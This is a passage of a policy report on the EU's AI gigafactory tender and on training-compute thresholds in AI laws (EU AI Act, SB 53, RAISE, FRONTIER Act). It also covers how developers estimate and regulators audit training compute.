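| Nvidia RTX 6000 Blackwell | 0.68 | 36,800 | 58,800 | 110,300 | 147,100 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 25,000 | 40,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| AMD MI355X | 2.32 | 10,800 | 17,200 | 32,300 | 43,100 |
| Nvidia B200 | 3.20 | 7,800 | 12,500 | 23,400 | 31,300 |
| Google TPU v7 | 3.34 | 7,500 | 12,000 | 22,500 | 29,900 |
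| Nvidia B300 in a GB300 rack | 4.55 | 5,500 | 8,800 | 16,500 | 22,000 |
| AMD MI455X | 6.80 | 3,700 | 5,900 | 11,000 | 14,700 |
| Nvidia Rubin in a Vera Rubin rack | 7.26 | 3,400 | 5,500 | 10,300 | 13,800 |

A "100,000-processor" gigafactory built with Nvidia's Rubin chips needs fewer than 14,000 processors, or 192 racks of 72. JUPITER has about 24,000. The recital calls for three to four times as many processors as the best AI factory, so such a site would not meet its literal wording, although it would have four times JUPITER's computing power by the tender's measure.

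The press has often missed the conversion. Reporting on the launch in July, Stan wrote that each gigafactory would house "at least 100,000 cutting-edge AI chips". In fact, the minimum is measured in H100-equivalents, applies at full scale rather than when a site opens, and is only 75,000 for four of the seven sites. A site with 100,000 Rubin chips would count as 726,000 H100-equivalents, more than the combined full-scale minimum of 600,000 for all seven gigafactories. The mistake is understandable, because EuroHPC JU's own web page for the call describes the requirement as a number of processors and doesn't mention the conversion.

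The official conversion is only one way to compare sites. A site with 22,000 B300s would count as 100,000 H100-equivalents under the tender, but for a company training models in 16-bit arithmetic, it would be about as fast as 55,000 H100s.

### Gigafactories with several sites

A single consortium can build a gigafactory on several sites if very fast networks connect them and they work as "an integrated technical entity". Neither the regulation's article on gigafactories nor the main technical requirements of the tender set a minimum network speed. This allows for better technology, but it could also lead to disagreement about whether two sites are integrated.

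At full scale, at least one site must have 75,000 H100-equivalents. For Lot 2, the remaining 25,000 can be elsewhere. The tender gives the example of 75,000 in one member state and 50,000 in another, which together count as a large gigafactory. The largest site in Lot 2 might therefore be no bigger than one in Lot 1. In the tender's example, a customer who needs 100,000 H100-equivalents for one training run would have to spread it over two countries.

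The scoring rules do not fit this example well. Bidders receive up to 25 points for their size at full scale, but under Annex 5, only sites large enough to be gigafactories by themselves count. The second site, with 50,000 processors, is too small, which leaves 75,000. The Lot 2 formula officially starts at 100,000 and gives zero points for 75,000. A consortium could therefore qualify for the large category because of its second site but get no points for that site's size.

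### What a qualifying consortium receives and owes

Reaching the minimum only allows a consortium to compete. Evaluators then rank the bids, and size accounts for an eighth of the final score. A Lot 2 bidder that plans 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 100,000 gains 5 points out of 100 overall. In Lot 1, going from 75,000 to 100,000 gains the same 5 points. Larger sites get no further credit, so a bidder has little reason to build one unless it expects to find customers.

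The EU and the participating countries promise to buy computing time from the winners for five years after a site opens, rather than giving them a construction grant. This gives the consortium a guaranteed customer when it looks for investors. Most of the purchases will go beyond raw processor time to include software platforms for developing models, and finished models that small companies and public offices can use directly. Bidders quote an hourly price per chip, and evaluators divide it by the chip's performance score before comparing bids. A generous score helps a bidder in two ways, by reducing the number of chips it needs and by making its price look lower. For the B300, a score of 4.55 instead of 3.6 makes the same price look about 20 per cent cheaper.

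The EU pays at most 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating countries must at least match its contribution. This weakens the incentive to build the cheapest site that qualifies. The 22,000 B300s for a minimal Lot 2 site would cost about $880 million at $40,000 each. Even if other equipment doubled that cost, the EU could pay only about $300 million, far less than the €1 billion ceiling for the two phases together. To receive the full €1 billion, a consortium would have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment.

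In return, the consortium accepts several duties:

- **European control.** The coordinator, which leads the project, must be an EU company that Europeans control. EuroHPC JU looks beyond majority ownership to special voting rights, the composition of the board, and commercial or financial ties. Other members can come from a long list of countries that includes the United States.
- **Public oversight.** Representatives of the Commission and the paying countries must approve any major change of ownership or purpose, as well as agreements with foreign users that could threaten the EU's interests.
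- **Security.** Operational data must stay in the EU, and qualified staff in the EU must run the critical systems. The operator must screen all users, including those who rent through another company, and take extra precautions for sensitive work such as defence research.
- **Sustainability.** Evaluators give up to 10 of the 100 technical points for clean energy, efficiency and low water use, and reject any bid that gets fewer than 5.

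Most of these duties concern who controls the facility and how it operates, and none depends on whether anyone uses the site to train a dangerous model. The EU deals with that risk through the AI Act.

### Delays and criticism

Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. In October EuroHPC JU moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to the headline of Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of offers is weak evidence of low interest, because companies tend to submit large bids shortly before a deadline and the original deadline was still three weeks away. In November EuroHPC JU extended the Lot 1 deadline again, to 4 February 2027. Its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that some member states needed more time to approve their budgets and commit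 money. The Lot 2 deadline stayed at 3 December.

Companies have also shown interest. Stan (2026) reports in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* that Nokia, Telia and three other companies announced a joint bid in mid-November. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the EU had raised the number of sites to seven because of strong interest in an earlier round. However, expressing interest costs a company little compared with building a gigafactory, which costs at least €4 billion to €5 billion.

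The programme looks small beside the American sites. At their minimum full-scale sizes, the seven gigafactories together would have about two-fifths of the capacity of Colossus 2 in November 2026, and in the first phase about 15 per cent. These comparisons are rough because Epoch AI and EuroHPC JU convert chips differently. Funding is also uncertain, since the EU has committed €1 billion and the other €4 billion depends on the next budget. Supporters can reply that the minimums are not limits and that public users will get much more computing time than they have now. This is a good argument for the programme as a service to European researchers and small companies, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the programme will let Europe train models as advanced as the American ones.

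Other critics doubt that Europe needs sites this large. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that the customers with enough demand to make a gigafactory profitable will probably include the American cloud companies that the EU wants to depend on less. The tender allows such companies to rent large amounts of capacity and exempts the services they sell from the general sovereignty conditions. Open Future also objects that building very large sites ahead of demand steers European AI towards projects that need sites of that size.

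The tender partly answers the first objection. Bidders that start with a few large customers must present a dated plan for finding a wider range of European ones, and the screening of users also applies to rented capacity. But if European companies do not come despite the plan, the operator will have to choose between American customers and idle processors. The second objection is harder to answer because the size requirement is based on a multiple of JUPITER's capacity, not on an estimate of how much computing Europeans would buy. The two phases reduce the risk somewhat, since officials can see how busy the first 25,000 or 40,000 H100-equivalents are before they pay for the rest.

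## Setting the number

EuroHPC JU got its figure of 100,000 by multiplying the capacity of an existing machine. A regulator that wants to base a safety duty on training compute starts instead with the models it wants to examine. It estimates how much compute they used, allows for error and growth, and counts how many other models the resulting threshold would cover. If there are more than its staff can handle, it has to start again with a shorter list of models.

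### From a list of models to a threshold

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends choosing models by rank, with the threshold set to catch the 10 to 20 most advanced. The alternative is to target a fixed level of capability, but better training methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach it.

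According to the study, regulators also have to match the number of covered models to the staff available to assess them. The threshold has to work until the next review, so if reviews are six months apart, it must allow for training compute to double. A low threshold can burden research institutions and small developers, and a sudden change can affect a company partway through a training run, which typically lasts two to six months.

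Suppose a regulator had wanted to set a threshold that caught the top 15 models by training compute in mid-2025. By then, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and estimated the compute of 25 of them. GPT-4 and Mistral Large 2 share fifteenth place among those 25, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The eight models without estimates include o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are probably large. If all eight used more compute than GPT-4o, fifteenth place would move up to 3.8 × 10^25. A threshold of 2.1 × 10^25 could therefore be too low by almost a factor of two, even if the 25 estimates were exact.

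Those errors are large. In its wider database, Epoch AI considers its "confident" estimates accurate to within a factor of 3, and its "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30. When a developer publishes too little about a model, Epoch AI often infers the compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

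A regulator that wants to catch all of its 15 models would lower the threshold to allow for such errors. Dividing 2.1 × 10^25 by 2.2 gives about 10^25. A regulator that wants the threshold to select about 15 models a year later would raise it, because training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. Multiplying 2.1 × 10^25 by 4.5 gives about 10^26. A regulator could therefore use the same list to justify either of the two best-known legal thresholds. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered all 33 models, and perhaps some of the 22 others that Epoch AI thought were probably below 10^25 but could not rule out. On its first day, the 10^26 threshold would have covered only two of the models with estimates, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4.

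### The current rules

The main thresholds for training compute in late 2026 are these:

| Rule | Operations | Other conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | More than 10^23 | The model can generate text, speech, images or video | In use since 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 | The model is general-purpose | Duties apply since August 2025 |
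| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Computing cost above $100 million in the version signed in 2025 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 | Further criteria on technology and risk | In force since January 2026 |
| US Treasury rule on investment in China | 10^23 to notify, 10^25 for a ban | 10^24 for a ban if the training data is mainly biological | In force since January 2025 |
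| FRONTIER Act (US) | More than 10^26 | Revenue and spending for the heavier duties | Bill in the House of Representatives |

The AI Act applies its threshold to the "cumulative amount of computation used for training". It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities", which Erben and colleagues explain as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the threshold or will pass it.

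A presumption places the burden of proof on the provider, so the Commission does not have to show that the model is dangerous. The provider can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute, but the duties continue to apply if the Commission rejects the argument. This is hard to argue before training because there is no model to test yet. Erben and colleagues suggest that the provider could compare the planned design with existing models.

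The right to rebut the presumption should become more useful over time. The threshold is fixed, but the legal concept behind it refers to the most advanced models, which keep improving. A company that trains a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP today could plausibly argue that the model is far less capable than the most advanced ones. But officials need time to review each argument, so the Commission can't rely on rebuttals if a hundred providers have the same good case.

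The 10^23 figure has a weaker legal effect. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of tasks, without giving a number. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission added 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose, reasoning that a model with a billion parameters typically takes about that much compute to train. A large model that only transcribes speech can exceed 10^23 without being general-purpose. Providers of general-purpose models have lighter duties than providers of models above 10^25, mainly to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

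California's definition of a "frontier model" includes the 10^26 threshold, so a developer can't escape the duties by showing that its model is harmless, and the state can't designate a dangerous model below the threshold. All developers of frontier models have some safety and transparency duties. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, those with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year must also publish a company-wide safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that bring it closer to California's law, including one that adopts the same revenue figure.

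South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the threshold to a presidential decree. Developers above the threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and report the results to the science ministry.

The Treasury rule is instead meant to keep American money and expertise out of Chinese AI development. It bans certain investments in companies that develop systems above 10^25 operations and requires investors to notify the Treasury of others above 10^23. The notification threshold is a hundred times lower, but if it catches a harmless investment, the investor only has to file some paperwork rather than give up the deal.

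### The federal bill

The United States still has no general federal law on advanced models. The main bill with a compute threshold is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

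The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", including later fine-tuning by the developer. It then sorts developers by money, adding up the figures for affiliated companies over the previous 36 months:

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents |
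| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a safety framework, register, pay for an annual audit |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier to assess the company continuously |

The bill's revenue threshold for a large developer is $50 million over three years, or less than $17 million a year, which is about a thirtieth of California's. A start-up that has raised billions and sold little could therefore count as a large developer under the bill but have only the basic duties in California. A laboratory with no product would have only the basic duties under either set of rules, however much it spent.

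According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would stop states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risks. It targets the laws in California and New York and a similar one in Illinois. This makes the choice of the federal threshold more important, because a state could no longer set a lower threshold to cover models that Congress had missed.

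The bill tells the Commerce Department to set the thresholds so that they cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and no others. No single number can do that, because any compute threshold will cover some that don't present this risk and miss some that do. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn call this being "over- and under-inclusive". The bill lets the department raise the thresholds but not lower them, so it could only correct the over-inclusion.

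### Why 10^25 and 10^26

Legislators have said little about how they chose these numbers. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn observe that the EU and the United States adopted different thresholds without giving reasons for them. The Commission's public explanation is that the capabilities of models above 10^25 "are not yet well enough understood". That is a reason for caution, but it would equally justify a threshold of 3 × 10^24 or 5 × 10^25.

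EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. Four of the models on Epoch AI's later list were public by then: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The largest was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^25 therefore covered the leading models of the day and hardly anything else. The 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden five weeks earlier, covered no known model at the time. Grok-3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

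The European threshold was meant for existing models and the American one for the next generation, even though the AI Act requires testing, risk reduction and security, while the executive order only required reports. The EU's right of rebuttal partly makes up for this.

California and New York kept 10^26 after models had begun to exceed it, so the threshold now covers existing models as well as future ones. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report that Anthropic, whose models the California law covers, called it "an acceptable starting point" and warned that some powerful models might fall below it. Using a familiar number still helps developers, since one that sells in Europe, California and South Korea has two main thresholds to track instead of three.

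### How many models the thresholds cover

The counts have risen quickly. Epoch AI knows of only two models from 2020 trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, but developers released over 40 in 2023. By May 2025, Epoch AI had counted at least 324. In mid-2025, its latest published list of models above the EU's higher threshold contained the 33 mentioned above.

Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast the numbers up to 2028 in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They start with all the compute that AI companies will use for any purpose. One detailed analysis puts its growth at 3.4-fold a year, whereas the historical growth in training compute suggests 6.3-fold. They give the first figure three times the weight of the second, for a weighted average of about 4.1. They then assume that 40 per cent of the total goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.

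Finally, they divide this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, released models used 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP in all, and about 90 per cent of that went into models within a factor of ten of the largest, Gemini 1.0 Ultra. After subtracting Gemini 1.0 Ultra's own 5 × 10^25, about 7 × 10^25 was left for its nearest rivals, or enough for three models of GPT-4's size. With a much larger total in 2028, the same pattern produces many more models above any fixed threshold:

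| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Epoch AI made its own forecast, starting instead from the cost of the largest computing cluster. It expects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and 235 by 2030. Steady growth between those dates would give about 120 at the end of 2028, which is 50% more than Kumar and Manning's median but within their range. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. Erben and colleagues show how wide the uncertainty can be, with predictions ranging from 25 to 2,007 for the number of models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026.

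The number of models that a regulator supervises will differ from all of these figures. Kumar and Manning use a database of notable models, which misses many smaller ones. They also leave out companies that modify someone else's model, though these companies may acquire duties of their own. Their count also includes Chinese models that nobody offers in Europe and video generators that may not be general-purpose under the AI Act. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3, but they could legally count as two.

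Even the low ends of Kumar and Manning's ranges for the end of 2028 are well above the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues want a threshold to cover. A threshold at a tenth of the largest training run so far would stay much closer to that target. Kumar and Manning's median estimate is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

### Moving the threshold tenfold

Legislators nearly always choose powers of ten, so the usual alternative to a threshold is one ten times higher or lower. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list shows who such a change would have affected. The table gives each developer's largest model for which Epoch AI had an estimate.

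| Developer | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Probably |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes | Unclear |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth (in training) | 5.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | Yes | Unclear |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
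| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Aramco | Metabrain | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Inflection AI | Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | On the line | No |

Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would have freed eight of the twelve developers from the heavier duties: Meta, Zhipu AI, ByteDance, Mistral, Nvidia, Aramco, Huawei and Inflection. Two would have stayed, and whether OpenAI and Google would have joined them depends on newer models, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which Epoch AI had no estimate. The change would have suited a regulator with a small staff, and it would have freed Mistral, Europe's leading developer. But it would also have freed Meta and several Chinese companies that were not far behind the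 leaders.

Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would have brought in Alibaba, whose Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24, and DeepSeek, whose V3 used about 3 × 10^24. DeepSeek is the best argument for a lower threshold, because its R1 model, built on V3, came close to OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests in January 2025 but fell below the 10^25 threshold. But a threshold of 10^24 would also have covered dozens of less capable models. The Commission can designate a single model like R1, which takes less work than supervising everyone above 10^24. California has no such power, so a higher threshold there is more likely to miss an important model.

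The list is about a year and a half old. At four- to fivefold growth a year, the leading training runs have probably become about ten times larger since then. A legislator who liked the effect of a 10^25 threshold in mid-2025 would need roughly 10^26 for the same effect today.

### Why proposals differ so widely

Some disagreements about the number are really disagreements about how bad it would be to miss a dangerous model. As a simple rule, a duty is worth applying to a model if

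chance that the model is dangerous × harm that the duty would prevent > cost of the duty

The FRONTIER Act counts $1 billion in property damage as catastrophic. If a reporting duty costs $100,000 per model and would prevent that much harm, it is worthwhile for any model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. A full outside assessment that costs $10 million is worthwhile only if that chance is above 1 in 100. A report is less likely than an assessment to prevent the harm, which narrows the gap, but a cheap duty can still justify a lower threshold than an expensive one.

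The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, estimates the harm to be far greater. It expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty to prevent this. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require international monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, a threshold 6,250 times lower than 100,000.

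The number 16 follows from the treaty's aim. To enforce a ban on training, inspectors have to find every cluster that could carry out a forbidden run in secret. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform 10^24 operations in seven hours, so a monitoring threshold of that size would be useless. With 1,000 H100s the run takes 29 days, and with 100 it takes almost ten months. With 16 it takes five years. By then, somebody would probably have noticed the run or the chips would have failed.

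This leaves some gaps. Ten hidden clusters of 16 H100s could finish the run in six months if their owners found a way to train across them. Better training methods would also make smaller runs more dangerous, so the draft restricts some AI research as well as computing.

The treaty would affect a great many harmless users. At the $35,000 per chip implied by the estimate for Colossus, 16 H100s with their networking cost about $560,000, which many universities, hospitals and small companies can afford. The authors accept this because they think a single missed training run could kill everyone. A reader who considers that very unlikely, or who doubts that governments could monitor so many sites without abusing the power, would conclude from the same figures that the threshold should be much higher or that there should be no treaty at all.

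A site that falls below the EU's 100,000-processor figure loses a subsidy but puts no one at risk, so officials could set the number as high as their budget and ambitions allowed.

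## Measuring training compute and checking declared figures

Developers cannot directly measure how many operations went into a model, so they estimate the total from either the chips they used or the model's design. Erben and colleagues point out that both results are approximations, because driver settings and compilers can change the exact number of operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), whose text PPC Land (2025) reproduces, let a developer use either method as long as it documents its assumptions.

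### The hardware method

The hardware method is the multiplication already used for the cluster of 100,000 H100s:

C = N × H × L × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, L the length of the training run in seconds and U the utilisation.

If a developer adds chips partway through training, it calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results. If it uses several types of chip at once, H is their average peak speed, weighted by the number of each type.

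H depends on the number format. An H100's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, so a developer that measured utilisation against the 16-bit peak but multiplied it by the 8-bit peak would report twice the true figure. When nobody can separate the formats in a mixed run, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed for the shortest format, which may overstate the total.

The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. This loses little information about capability, since extra digits barely improve a model.

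Utilisation is usually between 20 and 60 per cent when developers train language models, because chips sit idle much of the time until data arrives from memory or other calculations finish. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on a family of models with public parameters, gives unusually detailed figures for the largest, Llama 3.1 405B. Utilisation was 43 per cent on 8,192 H100s, 41 per cent on 16,384, and 38 per cent when Meta trained the model on very long texts.

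These percentages describe the chips while training was running, but large runs often stop. Over 54 days, Meta counted 466 interruptions, or about one every three hours. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78 per cent of those to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Automatic restarts still kept useful training going for more than 90 per cent of the time. A developer that uses total elapsed time for L has to reduce U to allow for the stoppages.

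### The model method

The model method needs no information about the hardware:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word or part of a word, and in Llama 3 it averages about four characters of English. If the developer goes through the data several times, D includes every repetition. In one of the Commission's examples, training goes through the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

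The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which is two operations. The training program then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error. This takes four operations, because the program calculates both how to change the parameters in each layer and how much of the error to pass back to the layer before.

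The formula overstates compute for mixture-of-experts models if P includes every parameter, because only some are active for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion per token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the correct result is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25, about 31 times as much, and wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The Commission's guidelines define P as the total number of parameters, but offer the formula only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token.

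A smaller correction applies when a developer keeps some parameters fixed, for example while adding image recognition to a finished language model. Fixed parameters need about four operations per token instead of six, because the program does not have to calculate how to change them.

The formula also leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in the same text, and this work grows with the text's length. The guidelines therefore restrict the formula to models whose number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in an input. Every large language model easily meets this condition, so it excludes none of them. The Commission may have meant the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside the model. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384. For an 8,192-token text, a twelfth of the length is only 683, so the comparisons add little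 work. For a 131,072-token text, it is about 10,900, and the comparisons add at least two-thirds to the work.

### Both methods applied to Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to a case study by ttsugriy. The model method gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as the training budget in Meta's report.

For the hardware method, Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page covering the whole model family, gives 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405B model. Meta's report gives an average speed of 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip for the main configuration. This replaces H × U in the formula:

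30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 400 trillion FLOP/s = 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is about 17 per cent higher than the model method's. Stoppages explain part of the gap. If the chips did useful work for only 90 per cent of those hours, the hardware figure falls to 4.0 × 10^25. The comparisons between tokens explain most of the rest. Erben and colleagues calculated 4.06 × 10^25 with these comparisons included, and NVIDIA's count for an 8,192-token text is about 9 per cent higher than 6 × P × D. The chip-hours may also include some work after the main training run.

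The agreement depends on having a measured speed. The Commission's examples assume a utilisation of 50 per cent, which would give 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP for this model. That assumption might be far off for one of the examples, Model H, a language model with 1 billion parameters trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. The Commission calculates its compute as 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the model method, that much compute would require about 108 trillion training tokens, three times the highest token count the Commission gives for any other language model on its list. For comparison, *UberWeb* lists Llama-3.2-1B, also with 1 billion parameters, at 9 trillion tokens and 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

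Either Model H had an extraordinary amount of training data, or its chips did much less useful training than the Commission assumed. The Commission used Model H to help justify the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, but a model of this size could be above or below that threshold depending on how its compute is estimated.

Outsiders can also misestimate training compute by copying the wrong number. Notebookcheck attributed 39.3 million chip-hours to Llama 3.1 405B, but that is the total for three models and would give 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The case study by ttsugriy gives the training time as about 54 days, but that was only the period in which Meta counted interruptions. The published chip-hours imply about 78 days on 16,384 chips, and using 54 days instead would give 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Both estimates are above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but for a model trained with a fifth as much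 compute, the first mistake would give a figure above the threshold and the second a figure below it.

### What the Commission counts

The general rule in the Commission's guidelines is that a provider should count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The main cases are these:

| Use of compute | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
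| Reinforcement learning | Yes, under the general rule |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes, including samples the developer throws away |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training the models that a developer merges into a new one | Yes |
| Training a larger "parent" model that a smaller one learns from | No |
| Training a separate model to score answers | No |
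| Research and failed experiments that leave only lessons for humans | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. Synthetic data can therefore add much more to the compute total than the same amount of human writing. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If the generating model is as large as the one in training and the samples are equally long, each token the developer keeps takes 20 operations per parameter to generate, counting the discarded samples, and another 6 to train on, compared with only 6 in total for a token of human writing.

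In reinforcement learning, each token that the model generates and then learns from takes about eight operations per parameter, two to generate it and six to learn from it. The guidelines do not count the training of a separate reward model that scores the answers.

Erben and colleagues had advised against counting synthetic data at all. A developer can reuse it for several models, and an auditor can't reliably tell it from human writing or find out which model produced it. For example, 17 models generated the training dataset UltraFeedback, and many of their owners have not disclosed how much compute they used. However, an explanatory recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, so the Commission could not easily have left it out. The Commission's exemption for public data avoids some of the auditing problem, but a developer just above 10^25 might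 get below the threshold by publishing its synthetic data, which competitors could then use too.

The exemption for parent models is potentially larger. A company could train a parent with 10^26 FLOP and use its answers to train a small model with 10^24. The small model's total would include the compute used to generate the answers, unless they were public, but not the parent's 10^26 FLOP. If the company released only the small model, it might never have to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, although much of the small model's ability came from the parent.

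A merged model can pass the threshold even if none of its components does. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, uses another 10^24 to specialise each of three copies, and averages their parameters. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the base once, which gives a total of 1.1 × 10^25, although each copy took only 9 × 10^24 including the base. They would make an exception for a mixture-of-experts model built from existing models, and count only the largest component. Ten models of 10^25 each would then count as 10^25, whereas under the Commission's wording they would probably count as 10^26.

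A discarded training run does not count if the developer keeps nothing from it except what its staff learned. If the developer continues from a saved copy of the model, the compute that produced the copy does count. Casper (2025) instead recommends counting all the compute a project uses. This would stop a developer from relabelling part of a training run as an experiment, but it would also add the compute used for careful research to a model's total. Casper knew of only two public sets of guidelines for such accounting, the Commission's draft and a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies.

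For the 10^23 threshold, the rule is simpler. Only compute that directly updates a model's parameters counts, so generating synthetic data does not.

### Comparing the methods

Erben and colleagues found that the two methods give similar results when a developer discloses all the required inputs. When researchers have to guess some of them, the results usually differ by no more than a factor of two.

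They prefer the hardware method for regulation because it works with any training technique and does not require a developer to reveal its model's design or dataset size. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, where one fails about every half hour, they suggest that a regulator accept averages for the whole cluster instead of a log for every chip.

However, the Commission's exemptions make the hardware method harder to use. Chip-hours measure how long the hardware was in use, but not how much of the work went into the model rather than into a reward model or safety tests run on the same chips. A developer would have to reserve separate chips for exempt work or calculate its share with the model method. The hardware method also doesn't work if a developer generates synthetic data with another company's model over the internet, because the developer can't observe that company's chips. For this reason,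 Erben and colleagues warned against excluding particular techniques.

The model method lets a developer calculate each stage of training separately and produce a figure before training begins without forecasting utilisation. Ideally, a regulator would ask for results from both methods, as Erben and colleagues recommend, because a mistake in one is then likely to make the two results disagree.

### The permitted error

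The guidelines require a provider's estimate to be accurate, in its own best judgement, to within 30 per cent. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, slightly more than the threshold. The guidelines do not require a safety margin.

Instead, they require a developer that expects to stay below the threshold to track the model's compute throughout its life. The Commission treats all later versions made by the original provider as the same model, even after release. A company that releases a model at 9 × 10^24 and spends another 2 × 10^24 on updates must notify the Commission when it learns that the total will pass 10^25.

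### The one-third rule

A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the model is dense and the company trains all of its parameters, it crosses this threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is more than 5.2 trillion tokens, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

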